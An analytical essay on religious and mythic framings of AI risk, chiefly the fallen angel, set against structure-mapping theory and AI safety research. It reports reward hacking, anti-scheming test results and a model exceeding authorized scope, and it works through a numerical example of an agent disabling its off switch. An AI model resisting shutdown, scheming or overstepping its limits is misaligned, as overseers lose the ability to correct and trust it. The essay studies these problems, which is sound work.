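# The Fallen Angel, Prometheus and Other Mythic and Religious Images of AI Risk

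## What is a mythic framing of AI, and how can we tell whether it helps?

People who write about the dangers of artificial intelligence, including engineers and popes, often borrow an old story. They cast the AI system as a rebel angel, a golem, a genie or a summoned demon, and its builders as Prometheus stealing fire or the masons of Babel. Framing means presenting a subject through a particular story, image or comparison, so that some features stand out and others get less attention. A mythic framing takes its story from myth or religion.

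In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy VII wrote software that played old Nintendo games. It used a recording of a person playing to identify which numbers in the console's memory tended to rise, then searched for button presses that would raise them. It was bad at Tetris. When the blocks were about to reach the top of the screen, it paused the game and left it paused, which kept the numbers from falling as they would have after a loss. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) lists the case among failures in which designers rewarded only part of what they wanted.

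The same event also works as a story of rebellion. In this version, a maker gives his creature a task with rules and an ending, but the creature refuses to accept the ending. At the last moment it seizes the one power it has left and stops time, and no block has fallen since.

Both versions fit what happened on the screen, but the second gives readers the false impression that Murphy's program knew it was about to lose and cared.

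### How a story carries over to a machine

In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner describes how people interpret an analogy. An analogy has a base, the familiar domain (here, the source story), and a target, the thing to be explained. A mapping pairs the objects in one with the objects in the other. An attribute concerns one object, as in YELLOW(sun), while a relation concerns two or more, as in REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun). People drop the attributes and try to keep the relations. Someone who hears that the atom is like the solar system concludes that electrons go round the nucleus, not that the nucleus is yellow.

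People do not keep every relation either. The sun is both more massive and hotter than the planets, but people carry only the first relation over to the atom. Gentner explains this by systematicity, the preference for relations that belong to a connected system. Higher-order relations such as CAUSE, which take other relations as their arguments, hold such a system together. Mass, attraction, distance and orbit form one, and heat is not part of it. If the attraction weakened, the distance would grow, and if the planet were heavier than the sun, the sun would circle the planet.

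Some comparisons are between things that share attributes but no relations. Gentner calls these "mere appearance" matches and gives the example of a sunflower that looks like the sun. They can be charming, but they explain almost nothing. Calling a data centre a temple because it is large, it hums and few people may enter would be another example.

Once people have a shared system in view, they complete it. Whatever belongs to the system in the source and has no partner yet in the target gets copied across as a candidate inference. Gentner's *Analogy* (2025), an encyclopedia article on the four decades of research since, stresses that these inferences come with no guarantee. A person has to check that the pairing is consistent (one part of the source to one part of the target), that the inference does not contradict what is already known about the target and, where there is a goal, that the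 inference bears on it. For the Tetris program the check goes roughly like this:

| In the rebellion | In the program | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A maker sets a servant a task | Murphy gave the software a way to derive a measure and push it up | Yes |
| The servant does what the maker did not want | The software paused the game for good | Yes |
| It does so out of defiance | The search found the one button that kept the numbers from falling | No counterpart |
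| It will defy him again, in new ways | It will pause again wherever pausing protects the numbers | Mostly contradicted |

The first two rows make the story feel apt. The last two are what the story adds, and they are wrong.

AI brings rebellion to mind partly because of surface likeness. Gentner reports a 2015 experiment in which Trench and Minervino gave people scenarios whose plots matched films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, and asked for a persuasive analogy. 70% of them used the film when the scenario also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when it did not. A machine that talks will presumably call up stories about beings that talk, whether or not the plots match. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews another possible reason, a theory from the cognitive science of religion that people detect agents too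 readily because mistaking a wind-blown bush for a predator does little harm, while missing a real predator can do a great deal. The ease with which an image comes to mind is therefore poor evidence that it fits, although, as Gentner points out, surface and structure often go together in ordinary life, and experts get better at seeing structure alone.

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson make a bolder claim about metaphor. In *Metaphors We Live By* (2003, first published in 1980), they hold that metaphors organize what people do as well as what they say. English speakers talk of attacking positions, defending claims and shooting down arguments. When they argue, they also plan strategies and treat the other person as an opponent, and in the heat of the argument they forget that the opponent is giving up time in an effort at mutual understanding. Lakoff and Johnson call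 this highlighting and hiding, because the metaphor draws attention to the conflict and away from the cooperation. They ask the reader to imagine a culture that conducts arguments as a dance, and suspect that outsiders would not recognize the activity as arguing. They add that no metaphor can fit completely, because then the two things would be the same. Time is money, for example, but there are no time banks, and nobody gets an hour back. Their evidence is mostly English phrases, so it supports the claim about talk better than the claim about action, and experiments are needed to find out whether a metaphor changes anyone's mind.

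### What the AI side of the comparison looks like

To check an inference against the target, we need to know something about the target, which for most current images is a large language model or something that might develop from one.

Developers build a language model in stages. They first train a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, to predict the next fragment of text across a vast body of human writing. After each guess, an algorithm changes the settings slightly to make the right answer a little more likely. Learning to predict can produce more structure than one would expect. In a review, Freire and colleagues describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The experimenters found a representation of the board inside the model, and when they altered that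 representation, the model's moves changed. This falls well short of showing that a model understands what it writes, as Freire and colleagues note.

Developers next train the model by reward. The model produces answers, people or automatic checks score them, and the algorithm adjusts the settings to make high-scoring answers more probable. This stage strongly shapes the model's persona, the character it presents in conversation, such as a helpful assistant. Developers can then connect the model to a browser or a code environment and let it take many steps in a row. People call such a system an AI agent. Freire and colleagues prefer the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy but whose objectives and limits still depend on human design and use.

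No one writes the finished system's goals into it line by line. Developers supply text and scores, and the system develops whatever habits these produce. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. One common form is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Similar early cases include the paused Tetris game and another item on Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's list, a learning system that rode a bicycle in circles around its target because circling earned reward.

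Failures like these are funny, but some researchers fear the same kind of failure in a superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans in nearly every field of thought. Their reasons don't depend on myth. Nick Bostrom's 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will* gave two of them their usual form. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, so it wouldn't necessarily be kind. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would have the same reasons to keep running and to gain resources and influence. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker add a third reason. When ordinary security fails, somebody loses money or privacy and the engineers try again. With a superintelligent system there might be no second try, so its safeguards would have to work every time, which they believe no safeguard does.

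That last argument is weak because it assumes that failure comes all at once. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker treat control of a superintelligence as either complete or absent, but none of the failures in their own timeline was total, since people survived each one. They would answer that the timeline covers only narrow systems. That is true, so the timeline cannot show whether a superintelligence would fail all at once.

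None of these arguments depends on an AI rebelling. The 2016 paper, quoting an earlier one by Yampolskiy, calls the film plot in which a machine becomes self-aware and turns on humanity "probably the least likely path" to dangerous AI. It describes malicious people, design errors and the system's environment as more likely causes. That judgement predates the current kind of language model.

### Illustration, reasoning and belief

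How much harm a bad match can do depends on what somebody is using the story for.

In its mildest use, a mythic image illustrates an explanation that is complete without it. For example, a writer might explain reward hacking in plain terms and then mention a genie.

Other people reason from the story and draw conclusions they have not reached any other way. Statesmen do this with history. A Rockefeller Foundation essay on metaphors for AI describes the 1965 dispute inside Lyndon Johnson's administration over what to do about Vietnam, under the heading "More like Munich or more like Korea?" Choosing the precedent went a long way towards choosing the policy. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker reason from religion in a similar way. They write that many people grow up with serving God as a terminal goal, one pursued for its own sake, and that some later discard it as a bias. They ask whether a superintelligent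 machine might discard its built-in friendliness in the same way. The comparison raises a real possibility but cannot show that it is likely. People who lose their faith usually had other commitments that conflicted with it, to truth or to their families, and we would have to study a trained system to learn whether it has anything comparable.

A mythic framing can also be a literal belief, held by people who no longer treat it as a comparison. In *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, Cheng and Murthy (2026) argue that chat interfaces push users towards taking the human metaphor literally, and they mention users who see a language model as God or as an intermediary to God. Their essay is about design and does not count such users. It does suggest why people might drift from one use of a framing to the next, since the interface keeps repeating the likeness to humans and puts the differences in the smallest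 type on the screen.

### Four tests

The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, has surveyed 55 analogies for AI that turn up in policy debates. The survey, the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, takes the view that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. For a metaphor taken whole that seems right. The inferences people draw from it are another thing, and those can be plainly false. So it makes sense to question the inferences, and four questions cover most of what can go astray:

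1. Which parts of the story correspond to something real?
2. Does it lead us to expect anything that a plain description would not?
3. Whom does it make responsible?
4. What action does it suggest?

The first check is Gentner's, and it works best on relations. If a genie and a reward-trained system both deliver what someone specified instead of what they meant, that is a good reason to compare them. An uncanny voice shared by a demon and a chatbot is a much weaker reason.

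An image can pass the first test and still not be useful, so the second test matters too. It draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which Freire and colleagues summarize. A chess player facing a computer can usefully say that the program "wants" to protect its queen, because this predicts the next move faster than any account of the circuits and implies nothing about the program's inner life. By that standard, talk of wants or even rebellion is fine where it predicts behavior well, but in the Tetris case it predicts badly. Someone who believed the program was rebelling would expect it to resist being switched off, while someone who knew about the numbers would expect it to keep losing at Tetris and to stop pausing as soon as Murphy disabled the button.

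A description is plain, for this test, if its terms can be traced to something a person can measure or change. It will still contain metaphors. "Reward" and "learning" are borrowed words, and so is "hallucination", the usual term for a model's false statements. "Hallucination" is a worse choice because it suggests a mind that perceived the world and then lost touch with it.

Whether AI is described as an agent or as an instrument affects how people divide blame between the system and its creators, according to a finding by Petersen and Almor that Freire and colleagues cite. Freire and colleagues observe that even a sentence such as "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" casts the program as an agent. In the rebellion version the creature is guilty, whereas in the plain version Murphy chose a method that could count a frozen screen as success, and only he can answer for that choice.

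The last test is whether the framing points to a useful response. Calling an AI a rebel suggests chains, punishment or exile, even when the problem is a bad measure and the remedy is a better one. In a higher-stakes example from a survey by the Institute for Law & AI, international lawyers have likened autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals in combat, and each comparison has different consequences under the laws of war. The survey's entry for AI as a product points policymakers to procurement and safety rules. Its entry for AI as a "supernatural entity", with god-like AI and demons as the examples, has only "force beyond human understanding or control", which gives an official very little to act on.

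### Whose myths these are

Most of the stories in the English-language debate come from a narrow set of Greek, Jewish and Christian sources. Prometheus and Midas are Greek. The golem is Jewish, Babel and Moloch come from the Hebrew Bible, and the fallen angel owes most to Christian tradition. The genie, from Arabic storytelling, is an exception, and the American horror writer H. P. Lovecraft invented the shoggoth.

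Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal have done much to broaden the range of stories considered in discussions of AI. With Sarah Dillon, they edited *AI Narratives* (2020), a collection on how stories about intelligent machines have shaped the technology and people's understanding of it. They followed it with *Imagining AI*, on how different parts of the world see such machines. Dihal's Global AI Narratives project at Cambridge ranged from the *Iliad* to Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.* The *Iliad* is a useful counterexample to stories of machine rebellion, since the golden maidens who support the smith god Hephaestus as he walks have minds, voices and strength but never rebel.

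The *Liezi*, a Chinese Daoist classic, has a different plot. The craftsman Yan Shi presents King Mu with a mechanical performer that sings, dances and finally winks at the king's concubines. The king is angry with Yan Shi and means to execute him. Yan Shi quickly takes the figure apart to show that it is leather, wood, glue and lacquer, and the king is delighted. Here the maker answers for what his machine does, and he saves himself by letting the king inspect how it is made. This story does better than most of the Western ones on the third and fourth tests, but hardly anyone in the debate uses it.

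How people interpret machines also varies between cultures. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Spatola and colleagues, who showed people examples of human–robot interaction and asked how plausible various interpretations were. Among East Asian participants, those with stronger animistic belief (the belief that objects or places can have a spirit) were more likely to credit the robot with thought, but not with emotion. Among Western participants, stronger animistic belief went with crediting the robot with emotion, but not with thought. The study was about robots, not catastrophe, so we can't conclude from it which culture fears AI more. It does suggest that an image of AI that seems natural in California may not seem natural elsewhere.

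Religious vocabulary appeared early in AI safety research. In their conclusion, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker remark that theologians have analysed most proposals for safe AI for millennia, because God, as "the original designer of biological robots", faced a control problem with people. They equate the ten commandments with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, angels with friendly AI, free will with a non-deterministic algorithm, souls with uploaded minds, and the second coming with the singularity (the point at which machines overtake people). They also equate the physical world with an "AI box", an enclosure meant to keep a system from affecting anything outside.

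Some of these comparisons preserve a relation between things. Commandments and robot laws are both general rules that a maker gives to an agent, who must apply them to cases the maker didn't list, so it's reasonable to expect trouble with edge cases from both. Other comparisons rest on little more than a shared attribute. The input to a non-deterministic algorithm doesn't fix its next step, but that doesn't make the algorithm accountable, since a coin toss has the same property.

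The larger problem is that the list assigns the roles inconsistently. If the physical world is the box, then human beings are the AI and God is the engineer outside. If the second coming is the singularity, then God is the machine that arrives. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker acknowledge that it is not obvious whether God stands for the superintelligence or the programmer, and they leave the question open. If God is the programmer, the makers are responsible for the creature's faults, and the old arguments about how a good maker could produce a bad creation become unexpectedly practical. If God is the superintelligence, humans are subjects or worshippers and the story has no engineer. They close on this second reading, asking how anyone could control God and suggesting that nobody can. But that answer follows from casting God as the superintelligence, so their case that people could not control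 an actual machine has to rest on their non-theological arguments that human values change, programs always have bugs and proofs have limits.

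## What does the fallen angel explain about an AI that turns against its makers?

In the story of the fallen angel, God is in the programmer's position. He makes a mind far more capable than any human mind, makes it good and treats it well, and it turns against him anyway. That makes the story appealing to people who worry about superintelligence. Medieval philosophers also thought about it unusually carefully, because they felt they had to explain how an intelligent creature with nothing wrong with it could do wrong.

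### From a dead king to Milton's rebel

The Bible never tells the story in one piece. Chapter 14 of Isaiah contains a taunt against a king of Babylon, who boasted that he would climb to heaven and now lies among the dead. The poet calls him the morning star, fallen from the sky. The Latin for morning star is *lucifer*, light-bearer, and early Christian readers took the passage to be about the devil as well as the king. They joined it to Ezekiel's lament over the king of Tyre and to the dragon in Revelation, which drags down a third of the stars. By the early fifth century Augustine could present the result as plain doctrine. In *The Enchiridion*, his short handbook of Christian belief, some angels rebel out of pride and fall into darkness with their leader, while the rest stay happy with God. (The Watchers of the Jewish book of 1 Enoch are a different set of fallen angels, who come down to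 earth as a group.)

In *On the Fall of the Devil*, Anselm of Canterbury, an eleventh-century monk who became archbishop, has a teacher and a student discuss how the rebellion was possible. Analytic Scholasticism's *Anselm's 'On the Fall of the Devil' and the Will for Happiness* (2013) recounts how the teacher asks the student to imagine an angel to whom God has given only the will for happiness. Such an angel would pursue as much happiness as it could get. It couldn't do anything else, so Anselm calls it neither just nor unjust. A creature can be good only if it also has a will for justice, a disposition to do what is right because it is right, and can forgo an advantage for that reason. But then it can also fail to do so. *Why Can't the Devil Get a Second Chance?* (2017) points out that Anselm calls both dispositions "wills" in this dialogue and adopts the term "inclinations" (*affectiones*)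 only in a later work.

In Anselm's account, the devil wanted something that really was good for him, though Anselm doesn't say what it was. God meant to give it to the angels eventually and had told them to wait. The devil also wanted to stay good, but he wanted this more, and he took it.

Thomas Aquinas made the puzzle harder in the thirteenth century, because his angels have no bodies, and so no passions to cloud their judgement, and before the fall they have no bad habits either. He discusses their sin in question 63 of the first part of his *Summa Theologiae*, available in English as New Advent's *The malice of the angels with regard to sin*. He argues that someone who chooses a bad thing, such as adultery, has always made some mistake about what is good. But a person can also choose a good thing and disregard the rule that governs it, as when somebody prays and ignores the order the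 Church has set for prayer. This doesn't require ignorance, only a failure to consider something one should. The angel rightly wanted its own final happiness, but wanted to get it by its own power instead of receiving it from God. In *On Fallen Angels*, an extract from his first major work, Aquinas says more generally that a choice can be right on one consideration but wrong when all the relevant ones are taken into account.

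Most of what English speakers picture of the fallen angel comes from John Milton's *Paradise Lost* (1667), which gives the rebel a grievance and a plan. God announces that his Son will rule the angels, and Satan, one of the greatest of them, feels demoted. He leads his followers away by night, pretending that they are going to prepare a welcome for the Son, and then persuades them to fight. After losing the war, he disguises himself as a young cherub to get past Uriel, the sharpest-sighted spirit in heaven, and goes on to ruin Adam and Eve. When he is alone, he admits, "Pride and worse ambition threw me down."

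### What carries over to a machine

The part of the fallen angel story that applies best to AI is the idea that a being can be intelligent without being good. Aquinas takes "cherub" to mean fullness of knowledge and "seraph" to mean burning with love. He says Scripture calls the first sinner a cherub because knowledge is compatible with grave sin, while that kind of love is not. This is close to what AI researchers worry about when they cite the orthogonality thesis. For example, developers can infer very little from a model's skill at chemistry about how it will use that skill.

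The false show of loyalty also carries over to AI, but it comes from Milton and hardly at all from the theologians. Researchers say an AI system is scheming when it hides its aims from its overseers while appearing to cooperate. Satan's night march, under cover of preparing a reception for the Son, illustrates this well. Such deception is impossible in Aquinas's account, because the angel chooses in an instant and God knew beforehand what it would choose.

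The story of the fallen angel mostly doesn't match the loss of control over an AI. The angel disobeys, as engineers fear a powerful system might, but God never loses control of anything. Aquinas says God foresees both the angels who sin and the angels who don't, and "procures glory from both". Aquinas goes further in *On the Wickedness of Demons*, where God directs even the demons' attacks on people towards good ends. An AI company whose system copies itself onto somebody else's servers has no larger plan that the event serves, so the story, if anything, understates the danger.

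Its starting point is also wrong for AI. Aquinas argues that the devil cannot have been wicked in the first moment of his existence, because what a thing does at that moment comes from whatever produced it. A leg that is defective from birth limps from the first step. God cannot produce a defect, so the fault must have come later, from the angel. The same reasoning gives the opposite result for a language model. Its makers are fallible, they train it on text full of human vices, and their scoring sometimes rewards the wrong thing, so it may well limp from birth. (Further training can also spoil a model that behaved well, but in that case too somebody did the training.)

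This affects who gets the blame. The theologians were openly trying to clear the maker. The philosopher of religion William Wood explains in *Anselm of Canterbury on the fall of the devil* (2016) that if God is responsible for the first sin, then God is not perfectly good, and traditional Christianity is in trouble. So Anselm insists that God offered every angel perseverance, the help it needed to stay good, and that the fallen angels refused it. If John offers Tom a horse and Tom refuses it, Tom has no horse, but John has done nothing wrong. A company that describes its model as a fallen angel implies that it is blameless too, without having shown that this defence applies to it. People who try to build a free machine would not have God's excuse. The theologian Marius Dorobantu notes in *Artificial Intelligence as a Testing Ground for Key Theological Questions* (2022) that they would face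 God's own difficulty, since they would be "responsible for every ingredient, instruction, and process" that went into the machine.

Finally, Aquinas's angel makes a single choice, immediately after its creation, and its will is inflexible from then on. Developers can run the same AI model ten thousand times, get different behavior from it, change the training and run it again. They can then measure the share of runs in which it broke a rule, a rate that has no equivalent in the angel's single choice.

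### Resistance without pride

Pride is the part of the story that people remember, but the word can refer to conduct or to a motive. Aquinas defines it as not being subject to a superior when subjection is due. On that definition, an AI agent that overrides its overseers might count as proud whatever went on inside it. But he also gives pride a motive. The angel wanted a "singular excellence" that it would share with nobody, and so it came to resent the good of others. Milton dramatizes this motive, and readers attribute it to a machine when they call the machine a rebel.

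Even for the devil, this motive explains less than it seems to, because, as Wood observes, it leaves open how a sound mind came to rate itself so highly. Saying that the devil had free will is not enough either. If someone had to choose between a fortune and a jump from a twenty-storey window, and jumped, nobody would be satisfied to hear that he had been free to do it. Another philosopher, Scott MacDonald, suggests that the angels just failed to keep in mind that God is the highest good, in the way a man might go for coffee with a colleague and forget that he had promised to take his children to the park. Wood finds it believable that the man could forget his promise, but not that a similar lapse could lead to an act that earns eternal punishment.

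His own answer uses the economics of consumer choice. He treats staying good and the forbidden good as two products, and suggests that the angel's attention could serve as the money. Each curve on a graph joins combinations that an angel likes equally well, and a straight line marks the combinations it can afford. The angel chooses the point where the line just touches the highest curve it can reach. God then commands the angels to take less of the forbidden good than they can afford, in effect asking them to act as if its price had gone up. They could still afford the old combination and would enjoy it more. The good angels move to the permitted combination and accept being less happy, while Satan keeps the old one.

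In this account, Satan falls without hating anyone or changing his preferences. He just keeps doing what he was made to like after a new restriction forbids it. In the tradition, the fall is more perverse than this, and Wood recognizes the problem, so he adds two stages. First, Satan dwells on the forbidden good until he wants it more. Then his preferences invert, as in economists' models of addiction, until he wants nothing else. Wood introduces both stages with "let us suppose", so the model explains Satan's disobedience but only assumes his depravity.

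For an AI agent, the explanation can be even simpler. Suppose an agent values only finishing its task, with a finished task worth 1 and an unfinished one worth 0. If it keeps running, it finishes with probability 0.9. Its overseers have an off switch and will use it before the end with probability 0.2. The agent can leave the switch alone or disable it, which takes time and effort that subtract 0.05 from the outcome's value.

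| What the agent does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Disables the switch | 0.9 − 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Disables it and certainly pays a penalty of 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.05 − 0.2 | 0.65 |
| Disables it, with an even chance of paying that penalty | 0.9 − 0.05 − 0.1 | 0.75 |

With no penalty, the agent disables the switch. Nothing in the calculation stands for pride, resentment or fear of death. The agent would have the same reason to keep running whether its task were curing malaria or sorting invoices, which makes this a small case of instrumental convergence. More generally, the agent does better by disabling the switch whenever the chance of shutdown multiplied by the chance of success is greater than the loss from disabling it. Here the product is 0.18 and the loss is 0.05.

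The gap between 0.85 and 0.72 is 0.13, so a certain penalty above 0.13 reverses the choice. Anselm likewise argues that if the devil had been certain of punishment, he could not have chosen to disobey, because he could not have chosen something that would make him wretched. In his account, the angels knew they would deserve punishment but could not have known that God would actually punish them. If the AI agent expects to be caught half the time, the penalty has to exceed 0.26, and if it expects to be caught one time in ten, the penalty has to exceed 1.3, which is more than the whole task is worth. Such a penalty also leaves the agent's goal unchanged, so the agent has a reason to put effort into not being caught. In Anselm's terms, it has only the will for advantage, and the overseers have changed what is advantageous. It most resembles his imaginary angel with a single will, which he would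 not call wicked.

### What the example assumes

The arithmetic is easy, but people disagree about the assumptions. The argument assumes that the agent compares plans by their expected value, knows about the switch, can reach it, and is roughly right about the odds. It also assumes that the agent has one fixed goal and counts a shutdown as plain failure.

One could change that last assumption by giving the agent some credit for being shut down. If the credit is more than 0.65, leaving the switch alone becomes the better plan, because 0.72 plus a fifth of the credit is then more than 0.85. But if the credit is above 0.9, being shut down is worth more to the agent than carrying on, which gives it a reason to provoke its overseers into using the switch. The safe range depends on the odds, which change from one situation to the next.

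A different objection is that the agent might care about what its overseers want and treat a shutdown as information about that. If they press the switch only when a finished task would be worthless to them, the agent gains nothing by continuing in those cases. Disabling the switch is then worth 0.72 − 0.05 = 0.67, so the agent leaves it alone without any threat of punishment. This solves the problem only if the agent believes that its overseers know better than it does. An agent confident in its own reading of their wishes would again value disabling the switch at 0.85.

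The 0.05 that the agent loses by disabling the switch is also an assumption, and engineers can change it. If they make the switch harder to reach, for example by locking it in a cabinet, so that the agent would lose more than 0.18 by disabling it, the agent's best plan is to leave it alone. Unlike casting an angel out of heaven, this precaution doesn't depend on deciding whether the agent is wicked.

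The strongest objection is that today's language models, which learn habits from text and scores, may not be agents of this kind. A model that has learned to defer to people may never make a calculation like this one. The example therefore shows what follows for an agent that pursues one goal consistently. People have to test a trained system to find out whether it behaves like such an agent, and in which situations.

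### What the tests have found

Scheming is hard to test for because a system that schemed well would pass the test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues. They measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, across more than 180 simulated situations. OpenAI's o3, a model the company has since replaced, took covert actions 13% of the time. After the researchers trained it to read and reason about written rules against deception before acting, the rate fell to 0.4%.

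In their written reasoning, the models often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers made a model more aware of this possibility, it took fewer covert actions, and when they made it less aware, it took more. The researchers therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognizing tests.

Milton's Satan is polite to Uriel while hiding his purpose, and a scheming AI would likewise behave better when observed. But a system with no hidden aim could do the same if signs of being tested triggered more careful habits. The researchers used covert actions as a stand-in for scheming and built many of the situations to tempt the models into it. Their results show that models from 2025 would sometimes conceal things from the people overseeing them. They don't show that the models had the kind of settled intention that makes Lucifer a traitor,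 one that lasts from one conversation to the next.

A more recent case is closer to Aquinas than to Milton. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) describes how OpenAI dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorized. Overstepping is scheming only if the model also hides it. A system that exceeds its permissions while doing an assigned job resembles Aquinas's example of the person who prays but ignores the rules for prayer. Both have an acceptable aim but fail to consider the limits on how to pursue it. MacDonald's explanation, a failure to attend, is also more plausible here than it was for the devil. It is hard to believe that an angel overlooked God, but an AI agent several hours into a task could easily give too little weight to one line of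 its instructions.

On this evidence, the theologians' angel, who wants a good thing in the wrong way, is a better guide to an AI that turns against its makers than the proud angel is. Someone who expects pride will look for hostility and could miss a system that is only trying to complete its task.

### Does intelligence bring goodness with it?

Some Christians think the fear that an AI will turn against its makers rests on a mistake about intelligence. Micah Redding, executive director of the Christian Transhumanist Association, argues in his talk *Playing God* that Catholic and Orthodox theology rejects the orthogonality thesis. He points to the Trinity, whose three persons always act together, and to the theologian David Bentley Hart, who holds that the better a rational will knows the good, the more it will long for it. He also cites the end of the *Divine Comedy*, where Dante sees God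 and finds his own desire and will turning with the love that moves the stars. Redding concludes that "intelligence itself is alignment", so a sufficiently intelligent mind would want what God wants.

He sees that Satan is a problem for this view, because a superintelligent being, second only to God by some accounts, should not have been able to fall. He answers that Satan is more like a parasite or a virus, and not a superintelligence. The biblical scholar N. T. Wright calls Satan a sub-personal force, and the Catholic thinker René Girard says that he has no real being of his own. Dante's Satan is a monster who gnaws on corpses at the bottom of hell, stuck in ice that the wind from his beating wings keeps frozen.

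This does not resolve Redding's difficulty, because Dante is describing Satan long after the fall and the question is about the moment before it. Redding calls his answer a kind of consensus, but Aquinas doesn't share it. Aquinas thinks it more probable that the first angel to sin was the highest of all, because excellence is the motive for pride and the highest angel had the most excellence. *Of God and His Creatures*, an English version of another of his major works, has the same argument and adds that any will except God's can sin if left to its own nature. Aquinas compares the created will to a craftsman's hand. If the hand were itself the rule for engraving, it could never engrave badly, but it can go wrong because it has to follow a rule outside itself.

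Aquinas does support part of Redding's argument, however. He denies that any demon is evil by nature, because every intellect is inclined towards the good in general. On this view, no mind could have the deepest goal of filling the universe with paperclips, the standard example in discussions of orthogonality. So Redding is right that this tradition rejects the thesis as Bostrom states it. But the tradition keeps the part that causes the worry, which is that a mind of the highest intelligence, inclined to the good and mistaken about nothing, can still do something terrible.

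Aquinas also holds that the inclination to the good comes from God. A neural network gets its dispositions from training data and a scoring rule, so even someone who accepts everything Aquinas says about angels has no reason to extend it to a machine. Hart and Bostrom also mean different things by intelligence. For Hart, a rational will recognizes the good. Bostrom means roughly skill at working out how to reach goals, whatever they are, which is what benchmarks measure and companies pay for. *Before we rewrite theology for AI*, an article in the Canadian church newspaper The Anglican, objects to tying sin to reasoning at all: "Sin is not a flaw in reasoning; it is a turning away."

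Redding's practical advice doesn't depend on his theology. He takes from the biologist Richard Dawkins the idea that ideas replicate from mind to mind, and from the physicist David Deutsch the claim that they do so either by appealing to people's reason or by disabling it. He thinks drives hard-coded into an AI will mutate away over a few generations, so it is better to involve AI systems in relationships of reason, communication and trust. He may be right, but the story he is defending is an awkward case for this advice, because some of the angels fell even though they lived in the presence of God, which ought to be the best relationship available.

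Believing that enough intelligence guarantees goodness is risky because it removes the reason to check whether a system is good. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, connects this with Plato's question of whether the gods love what is good because it is good, or whether it is good because they love it. It warns that people who greet a godlike AI as a second coming are close to saying that "the good will be what AI chooses". Redding doesn't say that, but someone convinced by his argument who saw a very capable system do something alarming would have to conclude either that the system was less intelligent than it seemed or that the alarm was a mistake. In *Religion And Rogue AI*, the religion blogger religionprof (2026) worries less about an AI that rebels than about people who treat "the work of their hands as divine".

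### Could engineers build a Gabriel?

Bill Drexel, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, proposes roughly that engineers copy an angel who stayed loyal. In *Build an Angel, Not a Demigod*, a 2026 opinion piece for the *Washington Post*, he says AI companies should aim for a being that is cleverer and stronger than people but whose job is to serve them. He would rather they tried to "engineer a Gabriel" than a demigod.

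He suggests that engineers could build a version of original sin into a model, so that it is suspicious of its own intentions even when they look benign. They could also use the Hindu idea of dharma, a person's rightful duties, to restrain a system's tendency to accumulate influence and resources. He believes religious commitment changes behavior where secular ethics doesn't. He writes that religious people do better on measures such as charitable giving and recovery from addiction, while professional ethicists behave no better than their colleagues and, in one study, paid their conference fees slightly less often. He also cites Tim Hwang, who runs the Institute for a Christian Machine Intelligence and has published working papers in which feeding scripture to a model raised its scores on moral reasoning.

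The Religion News Service opinion article *AI needs to be trained on a theology of human dignity* (2026) also criticizes secular ethics, complaining that secular philosophers offer "a hodgepodge of different, least-common-denominator beliefs". It praises Anthropic for inviting outside comment on its constitution, the document that describes the behavior and values the company wants from its models.

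The original-sin proposal is more practical than it sounds, because a model that examined its own reasons before acting, on the assumption that they might be bad, would be doing something close to what Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained o3 to do. Their rules were about deception rather than devotion, so the fall in o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% supports written principles in general but doesn't show whether religious ones would work better.

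If the ethicists Drexel cites show that skill at moral reasoning doesn't produce good conduct, then a model's higher score on moral reasoning after reading scripture doesn't show good conduct either. His findings about religious people don't obviously transfer to software, because believers have congregations, families and a fear of disgrace, which a model doesn't gain by reading about them. He also says that most concerns about alignment revolve around an AI pursuing its own self-interest, but the agent in the shutdown example has none. The problem there comes entirely from its devotion to a cause, and the numbers in the example would be the same if that cause were religious.

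Dorobantu had raised other objections four years earlier, in reply to a 1986 suggestion that programmers might one day build a computational model of a saint. They would need either a complete theory of holiness or millions of correctly labelled examples of holy behavior. He asks who would be qualified to label them, and doubts that people could ever agree on the criteria. If they could, they would not need a machine to help them understand holiness. He also reports the theological worry that a machine made by sinful people will reflect their failings. Believers in original sin have particular reason to take that seriously, since the people installing the doctrine under Drexel's plan are subject to original sin themselves. The Immanent Frame, a forum on religion and public life, similarly complains that people discussing alignment tend to forget "how plural and contested" human values are.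 Drexel's examples come from two religions that disagree about much. The Anglican would reject the project at an earlier point, because it holds that AI systems have no true agency and that prayer is communion, which an exchange of information cannot replace.

Another objection comes from the story itself. In Anselm's account, the loyal angels had the same maker as the rebel, the same two wills and the same offer of help. When the student asks why the devil chose as he did, the teacher can only reply, "Simply because he willed it." That answer doesn't tell an engineer how to build an AI that stays loyal. Wood's account helps a little more because it at least distinguishes the good angels by what they do. They take the permitted combination even though the forbidden one is within reach and would please them more. The equivalent in the shutdown example is an agent that settles for 0.72 when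 it could have had 0.85. Testers can look for that behavior, but they have to do so in situations where the agent believes that nobody will find out.

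## What is gained and lost when an AI incident is told as a fall of angels?

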